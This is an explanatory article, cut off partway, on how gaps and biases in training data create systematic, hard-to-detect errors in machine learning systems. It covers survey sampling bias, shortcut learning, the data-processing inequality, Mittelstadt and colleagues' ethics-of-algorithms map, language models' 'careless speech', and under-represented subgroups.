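# Epistemic blind spots arising from limited and biased AI training data

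## Training data, blind spots and ordinary errors

An epistemic blind spot is a set of cases in which a machine learning system errs systematically, but neither its data nor its usual tests reveal the error. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and evidence, and here it concerns what a system's makers and users can find out about its mistakes. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives the rules for a task from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Banks use such systems to estimate whether a borrower will repay, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will appear for trial, and hospitals use them to read scans. Gaps and errors in the examples tend to carry over into the rules, and people who check the rules against more examples of the same kind will often find nothing wrong.

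### Learning from examples

Take a program that has to decide whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Its developers collect photographs, and people mark each one "smiling" or "not smiling". The photograph is the input, and the recorded answer is the label. Together these examples are the training data. The computer starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, the parameters. It compares the formula's answers with the labels, changes the parameters slightly so that the two disagree less, and repeats this many times. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the goal as finding the function $f$ that minimises

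$$E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[J(f(x),y)]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $J$ a penalty for a wrong answer, and $E$ the average over $\hat{P}$, the distribution of cases in the training data. The developers want a low average penalty over $P$, the distribution of cases on which people will use the system, but nothing in the procedure makes the two averages agree.

A formula with enough parameters can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. To catch it, developers hold some examples back from training, using one portion (validation data) to choose between versions of the system and leaving another (test data) untouched until the end. The score on the test data estimates how the system will do on new cases from the same pool, but not on kinds of cases missing from that pool.

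Those cases matter because the people, cases or questions a system will be used on, called the target population, are rarely the same as the ones somebody recorded. Data from a smartphone app under-represent poorer and older people, who own fewer smartphones. Hospital data on a disease may cover only the patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to examine further. A difference between the pattern of cases in training and in use is called distribution shift, and it can also come from time or place. Suresh and Guttag point out that data representative of Boston may not suit Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

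Suresh and Guttag's main illustration is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers have widely used to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They cite Shankar and colleagues, who found in 2017 that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on some categories, including "bridegroom", when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. A test set with the same mix of countries as ImageNet would barely reveal the problem, because even a classifier that got every Indian photograph wrong would lose at most 2.1 percentage points of accuracy.

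### Random and systematic error

Random error comes from the luck of which cases happen to enter a sample. It points in no particular direction and shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic error comes from how people selected or measured the cases, and more data of the same kind leave it where it was. (In machine learning the usual names are variance and bias, as *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review of the many meanings of "bias", explains.)

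A poll shows the difference. Suppose that a quarter of adults have a landline telephone and the rest have only a mobile. A proposal is favoured by 60% of those with landlines and 44% of those without, so true support is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 44 = 48%. A pollster who can reach only landlines calls 1,000 of them at random and gets a figure near 60%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Another calls 1,000,000 landlines and also gets 60%, with a margin of about 0.1 points. Both estimates are about 12 points too high and wrongly show majority support. The extra 999,000 calls measure the opinions of people with landlines more precisely, but they don't correct the error from leaving out everyone else.

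The gap in coverage is real, though the levels of support are invented. In the United States, 76.0% of adults lived in homes with only mobile phones in the second half of 2023, according to *Wireless Substitution* (Blumberg and Luke, 2024). The share was 90.1% among people aged 30 to 34 and 54.6% among those 65 and over. Adults in mobile-only homes are also more likely to smoke and less likely to have health insurance, so a landline survey would distort estimates of the nation's health as well as its politics. The Pew Research Center already found regular distortions in landline samples when only 23% of adults lacked a landline. In three of four Pew surveys, leaving out mobile phones moved the margin between the parties by four to six points, according to Research Live's *Landline-only surveys favour Republicans, says Pew*. The fourth survey showed no difference.

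In a much larger case, several surveys in 2021 asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three of them with the official count of doses. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May. A Census Bureau survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was off by 4.2 points, and its error ranges contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Ipsos had recruited its panel by postal address and given tablets and internet access to members without internet at home.

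Bradley and colleagues explain the result with an exact identity, which Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, had developed earlier:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

$N$ is the size of the population and $n$ the number of responses. $\sigma$ measures how much people differ on the question (it is near 0.5 when opinion splits evenly). $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer enters the data. Under random sampling, $\rho$ arises by chance and is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so for samples much smaller than the population the error is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the familiar random error that shrinks as $n$ grows. With some 255 million American adults, that typical $\rho$ is about 0.00006. For the Facebook survey, leaving its statistical weighting aside, a 17-point error implies a $\rho$ of about 0.011.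 That is some 170 times what chance would give, and because $N$ is so large it dominates the error, even though most researchers would dismiss a correlation of that size as negligible. Bradley and colleagues calculate that by April 2021 the 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than 10. Meng reaches a similar result for the 2016 presidential election, where about 2.3 million self-reported voting preferences would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He concludes that more data of this kind makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

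More data can help when they supply the kind of example that was missing. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds many photographs of women, and the gap narrows. Her colleague has a system that predicts how suitable job candidates are from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also adds many more records of women but, like the pollster with a million landlines, he is adding more of what he already had. The new records carry the same skewed ratings, so the system still rarely picks women.

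### What makes an error a blind spot

A systematic error becomes a blind spot when the evidence that would expose it lies outside the data. Bradley and colleagues could calculate $\rho$ only because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted the doses. The responses alone could not have revealed it, since they included no record of the people who did not respond. Reweighting the responses to match the population's known make-up helps only with characteristics that the surveyors recorded and chose to use. The Census Bureau survey adjusted for education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May.

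*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from image classification. The training data contain black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly, so a system may rely on colour alone and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Held-out photographs from the same collection would not expose the fault, and the system could score 100% on them, because they contain no white dogs either.

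Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and developers often send low-scoring cases to a person for checking. Lakkaraju and colleagues call errors with low scores "known unknowns" and errors with high scores "unknown unknowns". Checking only low-scoring cases will miss the white dog, which the system gets wrong despite its high score. Finding that error requires a correct label from someone who does not rely on the system. The search method that Lakkaraju and colleagues propose assumes that such errors cluster, as the white dogs do, so that finding one helps locate others. It also assumes that the data record features that distinguish the clusters. They note that without such features, no algorithm will do better than blind search.

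Cues like the dogs' colour, which predict the label in the training data but not in the target population, are called shortcuts. They also occur in real systems. The computer scientist Aleksander Madry told Communications of the ACM that X-rays showing tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older scanners, and that systems have learned to treat the scanner's digital signature as a sign of the disease.

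A blind spot is relative to a body of evidence. If a classifier fails on white dogs and the developers' test images include none, the developers will miss the fault, but anyone who owns a white dog could easily find it. Developers could test every subgroup separately, but to sort images into the right subgroups they must first guess which kinds of error to look for, and *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that nobody can realistically list them all. Public benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare systems, can help reveal blind spots only where they cover what the training data lacks. A weakness that shows up in test results, such as poor accuracy on blurred photographs, is an ordinary error. Developers can measure it, warn users about it and decide whether to fix it.

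### Unfairness and deliberate choices

People often say "biased data" when they mean unfair results, which are a separate problem. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it is. Societal bias is an objectionable feature of the world that accurate data record. Suresh and Guttag give the example that women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match the record. Whether it should is a question of values, which more data can't answer. Misreading the white dog, by contrast, is a plain mistake that wrongs nobody. Error and unfairness do often occur together. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest records overstate that group's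 share of crime, and this measurement error makes decisions based on those records unfairly harsh on the group.

A blind spot also differs from an omission that designers chose. Mitchell and colleagues mention a tool for assessing defendants before trial whose makers chose to ignore missed court dates older than a set limit. This gives the tool less information, but its makers know what they left out and can defend the decision. Every learning system also needs a built-in preference among rules, because many rules will fit any finite set of examples. *AI biases as asymmetries* traces this argument to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980 and adds that a well-chosen preference can reduce random error by more than it increases systematic error. One technique it lists is dropping outliers, the cases far from all the rest. This choice is deliberate, but it can create a blind spot if the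 outliers were the only records of, for example, a rare disease.

### Language models, and five ways data fail

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, until the model is good at predicting how a passage continues. Nobody has to write labels, because the next word serves as the label. That word is what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. In post-training, developers adjust the model further with smaller and more selective material: example answers written by people, ratings of competing answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. This stage strongly influences how the model responds to instructions and which requests it declines.

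Pretraining and post-training both leave out some of what users will ask about. Pretraining covers what people wrote down and collectors could copy, while post-training covers the tasks developers thought to include. If a fact appears in neither stage, the model can produce it only by inference, by luck, or from material that someone supplies at the time of use, such as search results.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "misguided evidence" for evidence that is unreliable or non-neutral because of the data behind it. This can happen in several ways. A dataset may contain too few examples of a group, or of a combination of traits, for the system to find a rule that works there. The outcome that matters may go unrecorded, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The data may also record a proxy for that outcome, such as arrests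 instead of crimes. A fact may appear so rarely in a text collection, perhaps only once, that a language model has little basis for telling it from a plausible falsehood. Whole languages and communities may be almost absent because little of what their members say and write is collected. A system's outputs may also shape its next training set, as when police patrol the streets it marks as risky and so record more crime there.

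## The argument of Mittelstadt and colleagues

The phrase "misguided evidence" comes from *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), a paper by Brent Mittelstadt, Patrick Allo, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Sandra Wachter and Luciano Floridi. They reviewed other scholars' work on the ethics of algorithms and sorted the worries they found into six types, which they present as a conceptual map of the debate. They call the six types "concerns", describe three of them as epistemic, and do not use the term "blind spot". The paper contains no experiments and does not measure how often any harm occurs or how serious it is.

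The map is organized around the steps by which an algorithm contributes to a decision. Algorithms turn data into evidence for a conclusion, and that conclusion leads a person or another machine to act. For example, a bank's software might turn a loan applicant's records into evidence that she will default, and the bank then refuses her the loan. The three epistemic concerns are about the evidence. Two "normative" concerns are about whether the action and its effects are acceptable, and a sixth, traceability, is about finding out who or what caused a bad result.

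### The six concerns

Evidence can be accurate but inconclusive. Suppose 12% of borrowers in the applicant's postcode default, against 6% elsewhere (the figures are invented). Of every 100 borrowers there, 88 still repay, and the correlation does not show that living there causes anyone to default. A bank that refuses everyone from the postcode will mostly refuse people who would have repaid. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this an unjustified action.

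Evidence can also be inscrutable, meaning that people cannot follow how the data led to the conclusion. The bank's formula may combine a thousand variables, or its supplier may keep it secret. The resulting opacity prevents the applicant from contesting the refusal and the bank's own staff from seeing a mistake in it.

Misguided evidence may be strong and easy to follow, and still wrong because of the data behind it. If a postal strike delayed payments in one region and the bank recorded them all as defaults, a simple rule with a strong correlation will mark the whole region as risky. The map links this concern to bias. On where bias comes from, Mittelstadt and colleagues rely on Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described three sources of it in computer systems:

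- **Pre-existing bias** comes from the institutions, practices and attitudes in which people build the system. Skewed ratings of job candidates are an example.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the technology. If a booking screen has room for only a few flights, the airlines at the top of the list gain customers.
- **Emergent bias** appears when people use the system in a setting that its designers did not have in mind. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a 2021 update of the map, give the case of a research hospital's algorithm that a rural clinic adopts. The algorithm assumes resources that the clinic doesn't have, so its recommendations are wrong there.

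The booking screen would favour the same airlines even if all its records were correct, so some bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense is not a case of misguided evidence.

The normative concerns remain even when the evidence is good. One is unfair outcomes. An action can be discriminatory purely because of its effect on a protected group, as the Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* notes in its restatement of the map. The other, transformative effects, covers slower changes in how people understand and organise the world that affect autonomy and privacy. A news feed that shows readers only what they already agree with is one example. Traceability applies to the other five concerns. When a data broker, a software company and a bank have each contributed to a wrongful refusal, it is hard to find the cause and decide whom to blame.

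### Garbage in, garbage out

The argument on misguided evidence takes up only a few lines in the original. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An algorithm reaches its conclusions by processing data.
2. Processing cannot add to what the data contain: "the output can never exceed the input".
3. So a conclusion can be only as reliable, and only as neutral, as the data behind it.
4. The data that people feed to algorithms are often incomplete, skewed or wrong.
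5. So some of the conclusions are unreliable or non-neutral, and the actions that follow from them inherit the fault.

Programmers know the idea as "garbage in, garbage out". For a precise version, Mittelstadt and colleagues point to the information theory that the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The relevant theorem is the data-processing inequality:

$$\text{if } X \to Y \to Z, \text{ then } I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

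$X$ is the fact of interest, such as whether a borrower would repay. $Y$ is the data, and $Z$ is the output of the processing, such as a trained system or its decision. The arrows mean that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, so someone who already had the data would learn nothing more about $X$ from the output. The mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

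Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. There are two ways to add up what $Y$ and $Z$ together reveal about $X$, depending on which comes first, and both must give the same total:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The bar means "given", so $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is the information $Z$ adds about $X$ for someone who already knows $Y$. The arrows imply that this is zero, which leaves $I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y\mid Z)$. Since $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is never negative, $I(X;Z)$ cannot be larger than $I(X;Y)$.

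The theorem is beyond dispute. Whether it supports the claim about reliability depends on what "the data" means.

### What the inequality permits

Suppose three people label the same photograph. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so a conclusion based on the majority is right 89.6% of the time, more often than any single labeler.

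The inequality still holds, because $Y$ is all three labels together. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, one label contains 0.28 bits of information about the right answer, the majority verdict 0.52 and the full set of three labels 0.59. The verdict contains less than the full set because it doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous, in which case it is right 98% of the time, or split, in which case it is right 80% of the time. A conclusion can therefore be more reliable than the individual records, but it can't contain more information than the whole dataset.

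Errors that the labels share do not average out. Suppose instead that one photograph in ten misleads everybody, and that each person labels the rest correctly eight times in nine. Each label is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of three is now right only 87% of the time, and adding labellers cannot raise that above 90%. Everyone agrees on the wrong answer for the misleading photographs, so a developer who checks the labels against each other will not detect those errors.

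Some systems benefit from this averaging without anyone arranging a vote. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to imitate chess players rated below a set limit (1000, 1300 or 1500). Such a model estimates how likely each possible move is. At a low "temperature", a setting that makes it nearly always choose the most likely move, it plays what most of the players would have played, which removes their individual blunders. A model could achieve a higher rating than every player it had learned from, but only at a low temperature and only if the players were varied enough to make different mistakes.

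*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) sets out the two conditions for this kind of improvement. The experts' errors must be uncorrelated, and every test case must be one that could have appeared in training. Blind spots tend to break one or both. A belief that all weak players hold is a correlated error, and the white dog could not have appeared in training.

*From Garbage to Gold* (2026) challenges the slogan with a medical system at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi. The system predicted first strokes and heart attacks from several thousand error-prone measurements and records, with little or no manual cleaning. It eventually covered 588,105 patients and did significantly better than doctors' usual risk model would be expected to do. This is good evidence against the view that every input must be clean. With so many overlapping predictors, one record can make up for a mistake in another. But overlap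 would not help if the hospital had systematically failed to record strokes in one group of patients, because the system would learn that the group rarely has strokes.

The inequality also assumes that the system learns about the world only through $Y$. A system that searches the web, runs an experiment or tests its own code has another source, $S$, and the limit rises. In the notation used above, Li and colleagues' result is

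$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y) + I(X;S\mid Y)$$

The extra term counts only the information in $S$ that was not already in the data. A search that returns web pages the model trained on adds almost nothing, while a new blood test can add information that no archive contained. Li and colleagues also say that independent noise in such a source cancels out over many training updates, whereas systematic bias builds up, much as it does with the labels.

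The claim that "the output can never exceed the input" is false if it is read as a limit on deduction. In 2026 AI models proved statements that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and computers checked every step. The models had no existing proofs to copy. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point about human mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without further outside information. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone.

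None of this violates the theorem. In Shannon's theory, whatever follows from the data is already contained in them, so a proof adds no information even if it took a century to find. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, "epiplexity", for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity can grow through computation alone.

However, computation cannot replace observation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computation can make better use of the information in the inputs but cannot create information about an outside mechanism. A model can work out what follows from a set of axioms, but it cannot deduce what a bridegroom in Pakistan wears or whether an applicant whom the bank refused would have repaid.

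The third step of the argument therefore holds only for facts that do not follow from what a system already has. On those facts, its conclusions can contain no more information than all its sources together, and nothing in those sources will correct an error that they all share. This narrower claim is enough to support the worry about blind spots. It does not imply that good data guarantee good conclusions, and there is a proof that language models trained on error-free text would still make some errors.

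### Why more data alone is no cure

Tsamados and colleagues, who include Taddeo and Floridi from the original paper, searched for work published between November 2016 and March 2020. They found 4,891 papers and kept 118 after full review. They retain the six concerns and reject as naive the view that, with enough data, an algorithm's evidence will become conclusive even if nobody can explain the cause of what it finds.

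One of their reasons is that many datasets reflect long-standing inequalities, which people rarely correct for. As with the skewed ratings of job candidates, adding more records repeats the pattern. Another reason is that those who collect data decide beforehand what to record. Systems that predict how hospital patients will fare use what staff can quantify, such as vital signs, and ignore things like a patient's will to live, which can also affect the outcome.

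They also mention Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here is an invented case with two drugs, each given to 1,000 patients:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases cured | 270 of 900 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Mild cases cured | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| All cases cured | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

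Drug A works better than drug B for both severe and mild cases, but looks half as good overall because doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients. If the hospital did not record severity, a system trained on these data would recommend drug B to everyone. Data from a million more patients treated in the same way would only strengthen the recommendation, whereas adding a column for how ill each patient was would correct it.

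Tsamados and colleagues go further and argue that more data can make matters worse by allowing people to find correlations where there are none. Adding variables can do this, but adding cases generally doesn't. Someone who tests 1,000 variables unrelated to an outcome, at the usual 5% threshold, should expect about 50 to appear correlated with it by chance. Adding cases doesn't raise that number, and it makes the chance correlations smaller, but it doesn't shrink correlations that come from systematic error.

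Most of their remedies draw on something outside the dataset. They recommend validating the data independently, testing a system in different settings, and publishing the model with its data and a record of where the data came from, so that outsiders can look for faults. Deleting sensitive variables such as ethnicity works less well, because a postcode may reveal the same information.

Mittelstadt and colleagues are more hopeful about synthetic data, such as computer-generated faces added to a collection that has too few faces of some kinds. The inequality gives a reason for caution, because an image generator's output about an under-represented group can be no better informed than its own training data and whatever guidance its developers add. The generator can rebalance a collection, but if its training data include few examples of a group, it will mostly produce variations on those examples.

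### Neutral by which standard?

In the third step of their argument, Mittelstadt and colleagues claim that conclusions are only as reliable and neutral as the data they are based on. They add that whether a process is neutral, and therefore whether its evidence is misguided, depends on the observer. Tsamados and colleagues report a case that makes this plausible. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that predicts reoffending without considering gender will rate women as riskier than they are. Somebody who thinks neutrality means ignoring gender will call the tool neutral, while somebody who thinks it means equal accuracy will call it biased against women, even if they agree on every figure.

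But if being misguided always depended on the observer, plain mistakes would become matters of opinion. The Facebook survey overstated vaccination no matter who looked at it. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) proposes a test of neutrality that doesn't depend on the observer either, under which a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no part in its results. The aim of a search engine is relevance, so if an advertiser's payments affect the ranking, the ranking is not neutral, and an observer who says it is neutral is mistaken.

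Much of this objection seems right. If the aim of the reoffending tool is to predict reoffending, leaving out gender makes it less accurate, and calling the omission "neutral" hides that. But the objection leaves open who sets the aim and what words like "relevant" or "qualified" should mean. Employers and rejected candidates may disagree about that in good faith.

Tsamados and colleagues define bias as a "deviation from a standard", a phrase borrowed from David Danks and Alex John London. This puts the original point better. The standard for reliability is a matter of fact, such as the official count of vaccine doses. People must choose the standard for neutrality, but anyone can then check whether a system meets it. The definition also explains why designers sometimes add a statistical bias on purpose to offset one in the training data. They make the system depart from one standard so that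 it meets another.

### Language models and "careless speech"

Wachter and Mittelstadt have since applied the argument to language models, together with the computer scientist Chris Russell. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry less about glaring inventions than about small errors, oversimplifications and one-sided answers that only an expert would notice. They call such output "careless speech". It is text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven faults:

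- It contains false or invented facts.
- It relies on a single viewpoint where several are well established.
- It leaves out context that the reader needs.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
- It gives no sources.
- It cites sources that it did not draw on.
- It summarises its sources wrongly.

They distinguish this from "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Developers do train their models to be truthful to some degree, alongside other goals such as helpfulness.

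Two of their examples closely fit the argument about data. In August 2023 ChatGPT wrote a biography of one of the paper's lead authors and gave the wrong place of birth, probably because the right one was not publicly available at the time of training. The model could not deduce it but answered anyway. In December 2023 Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web, explained why Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never had been. It linked to a *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, and mixed up the two men. The search had added a source of information, as in Li and colleagues' formula, but the model misread it. The formula gives only an upper limit on what a system can learn from its sources, and a system may learn less.

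Wachter and colleagues describe a mechanism called "common token bias", in which a model is more likely to produce a string of words the more often it appears in the training data. This resembles the majority vote in the chess experiment, and it works well or badly for the same reasons. If thousands of people write down the year of a famous event and a few make different mistakes, the most common answer will be right. If most of them repeat the same myth or belong to the same school of thought, the most common answer will be that myth or that school's opinion. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect models to do well on questions with one clear and frequently stated answer, and worse on complex or time-sensitive ones.

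A trusted source can also spread errors. Wachter and colleagues describe how an American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of the Scots-language Wikipedia, largely by swapping Scots words from a dictionary into English sentences. Few people who knew the language read the entries, so the mistakes survived. Developers treat Wikipedia as high-quality training text. In January 2024, ChatGPT answered in "Scots" as though the language were English with an accent. Wachter and colleagues don't show that the entries caused this answer, but one would expect training on them to produce this kind of error.

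Mittelstadt and colleagues reject the idea that more data will solve the problem, since it can make a model sound more convincing without making it more reliable. They put more trust in careful selection and annotation of data, long-term feedback from experts, and deliberate attempts to make the model fail. Their claim that language models "inevitably" produce careless speech is harder to assess. The examples come from a few systems of 2023 and early 2024, so they show that careless speech happens, but not how often or how today's models behave.

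How often an answer appears in the training text is also no longer the only influence on a model's output. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward a model for being right, even if the right answer is rare in that text. Li and colleagues describe many systems that improved this way. No such program exists for history, philosophy and much of law, so the argument mostly still applies there.

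One harm is that an individual reader may come away with a false belief, which is more likely because people tend to trust fluent, confident answers. Wachter and colleagues worry more about the cumulative effect. If many people get their facts from models that favour the most common account, knowledge becomes more uniform and minority views fade, which can itself wrong the people whose history disappears. They say it is too early in the technology's use to give a full account of these harms. Like the 2016 map, their paper identifies dangers without estimating how large they are.

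They had earlier proposed "zero-shot translation" as one remedy. The user gives the model a reliable text to summarise or rewrite, so that the facts come from that text instead of the model's training. The model may still summarise badly, but the reader can compare its answer with the original.

Wachter and colleagues also want a legal duty on developers to reduce careless speech. They found that European law imposes duties to tell the truth only in particular sectors, and that few of these duties bind private companies. The most promising precedent was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. In a statement about the paper, the University of Oxford (2024) said developers should also be open about their training data and their models' limitations, and build in fact-checking and confidence scores. Openness would let outsiders look for what is missing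 from the data. Confidence scores would help less, since blind spots like the white dog can receive high scores.

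## Groups and combinations with too few examples

Most datasets contain a few examples of the groups they cover badly. Suppose a hospital has records of 100,000 patients with chest pain, and only five of them are women under 35 who were having a heart attack. If four of the five happened to smoke, a system trained on these records may learn that young women rarely have heart attacks unless they smoke, and miss a heart attack in a young woman who doesn't. A different five patients could have led it to a different rule. The other records help only to the extent that young women's heart attacks resemble other people's.

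Training can add to the problem because it reduces the average penalty, and five patients in 100,000 contribute almost nothing to that average. If a formula cannot fit everybody, the version with the lowest average penalty will usually suit the majority.

### How error falls as a group grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how the error on a group depends on the number of examples:

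$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The loss is the average penalty for wrong answers about members of group $g$. There are $n_g$ training examples from the group and $n$ from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is error that examples from any group can reduce. The last term, $\delta_g$, is error that remains no matter how many examples of the same kind the developers add.

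House prices in two towns show why the first two terms differ. Suppose an extra room adds the same amount to the price in both towns, but houses in one town cost more overall. Sales in either town help to estimate the value of a room, but only sales in the more expensive town help to estimate how much more its houses cost.

The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast the terms shrink. With $p = 1/2$, the first term is $\sigma_g^2/10$ for a group with 100 examples and $\sigma_g^2/100$ for a group with 10,000. If $\sigma_g$ is the same for both, the smaller group's term is ten times as large. Halving that term takes four times as many examples from the group.

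Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and let the exponents vary between groups. The fitted $p$ was 0.47 for photographs of animals and 0.54 for photographs of vehicles, close to the value in the example. It was 0.20 for skin images from patients aged 55 and over, so halving the first term for that group would take 32 times as many examples. It was 0.018 for women in US census records used to predict income, so adding any realistic number of women would not shrink the term noticeably. The estimates are unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking them literally. The formula also applies only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples in their fits, so it does not cover a group of five.

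It implies that if groups differ only in size, even developers who care only about the average loss over the whole population should oversample the small ones. The best share of the training data for each group is proportional to $\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is its share of the population. With $p = 1/2$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples. The first term falls steeply and then flattens as a group gains examples, so in a proportional sample one more example from the 10% group reduces the average loss three times as much as one more from the other 90%.

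In practice, average loss is a poor guide to choosing the mix of groups in the training data. Rolf and colleagues found that it barely changed over a wide middle range of mixes, while the losses of individual groups could change a lot.

Calculating a good mix in advance is also hard. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half history and half fantasy. They fitted the formula to this sample and used it to choose the mix for a larger collection that should minimize the loss for the worse-served genre. On average this worked better than equal or proportional sampling. But when they repeated the exercise ten times for a collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

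### Which errors more data can reduce

To find out whether more examples will help a group, developers need to know where its error comes from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag, in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the error for a group $a$ into noise, bias and variance:

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

If the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, the resulting models would give different answers. Variance measures how much those answers differ. Bias measures how far the typical answer is from the best possible answer based on the recorded variables. Noise is the error in even that best answer, because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

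"Bias" here means only the error that arises when the type of model is too simple for the group, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. It does not include the landline pollster's error, because Chen and colleagues leave aside faulty sampling and faulty labels.

Here are some invented figures for a model's average squared error on two groups:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
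| Men | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Women | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

In simple models, variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. Four times as many records of women would reduce their variance to 0.02 and their total to 0.14, closing most of the gap. But if the extra 0.08 were noise, because the hospital never recorded a symptom that matters mainly in women, the hospital would need a new column instead of more records, as with the two drugs. If it were bias, the hospital would need a more flexible model.

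Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are harder to separate, but Chen and colleagues suggest a practical test in which developers train on larger and larger parts of the data and plot the group's error. If the error is still falling when all the data is used, more examples should help. Chen and colleagues also tried training a separate model for each of two groups, and in early results this raised the error for both because neither model could learn from the other group's examples.

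### Missing combinations

A dataset can have plenty of examples of every group and still lack a combination of traits. Suppose a hospital has two scanners and collects 1,000 scans:

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 480 | 20 |
| Scanner B | 20 | 480 |

Half the patients are sick, and each scanner produced half the images, so the data look perfectly balanced when each trait is counted separately. Yet the rule "scanner A means sick" is right for 960 of the 1,000 scans. Learning the real signs of the disease could raise accuracy by at most four percentage points, because the scanner rule fails on only 40 scans. Without those 40, the data would fit both rules equally well, as with the white dog. A system that learned the scanner rule would then call every patient sick at a hospital that used only scanner A.

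The number of combinations also grows quickly as traits are added. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 records would include about ten examples of each if they were spread evenly. Real records are not spread evenly, so many combinations will have no examples.

In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues give the example of classifying celebrities as old or young from photographs of their faces. The training data contained too many old men and young women. An ordinarily trained model was right only 56.7% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of age and sex, little better than guessing.

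### Chest X-rays

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 of them from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

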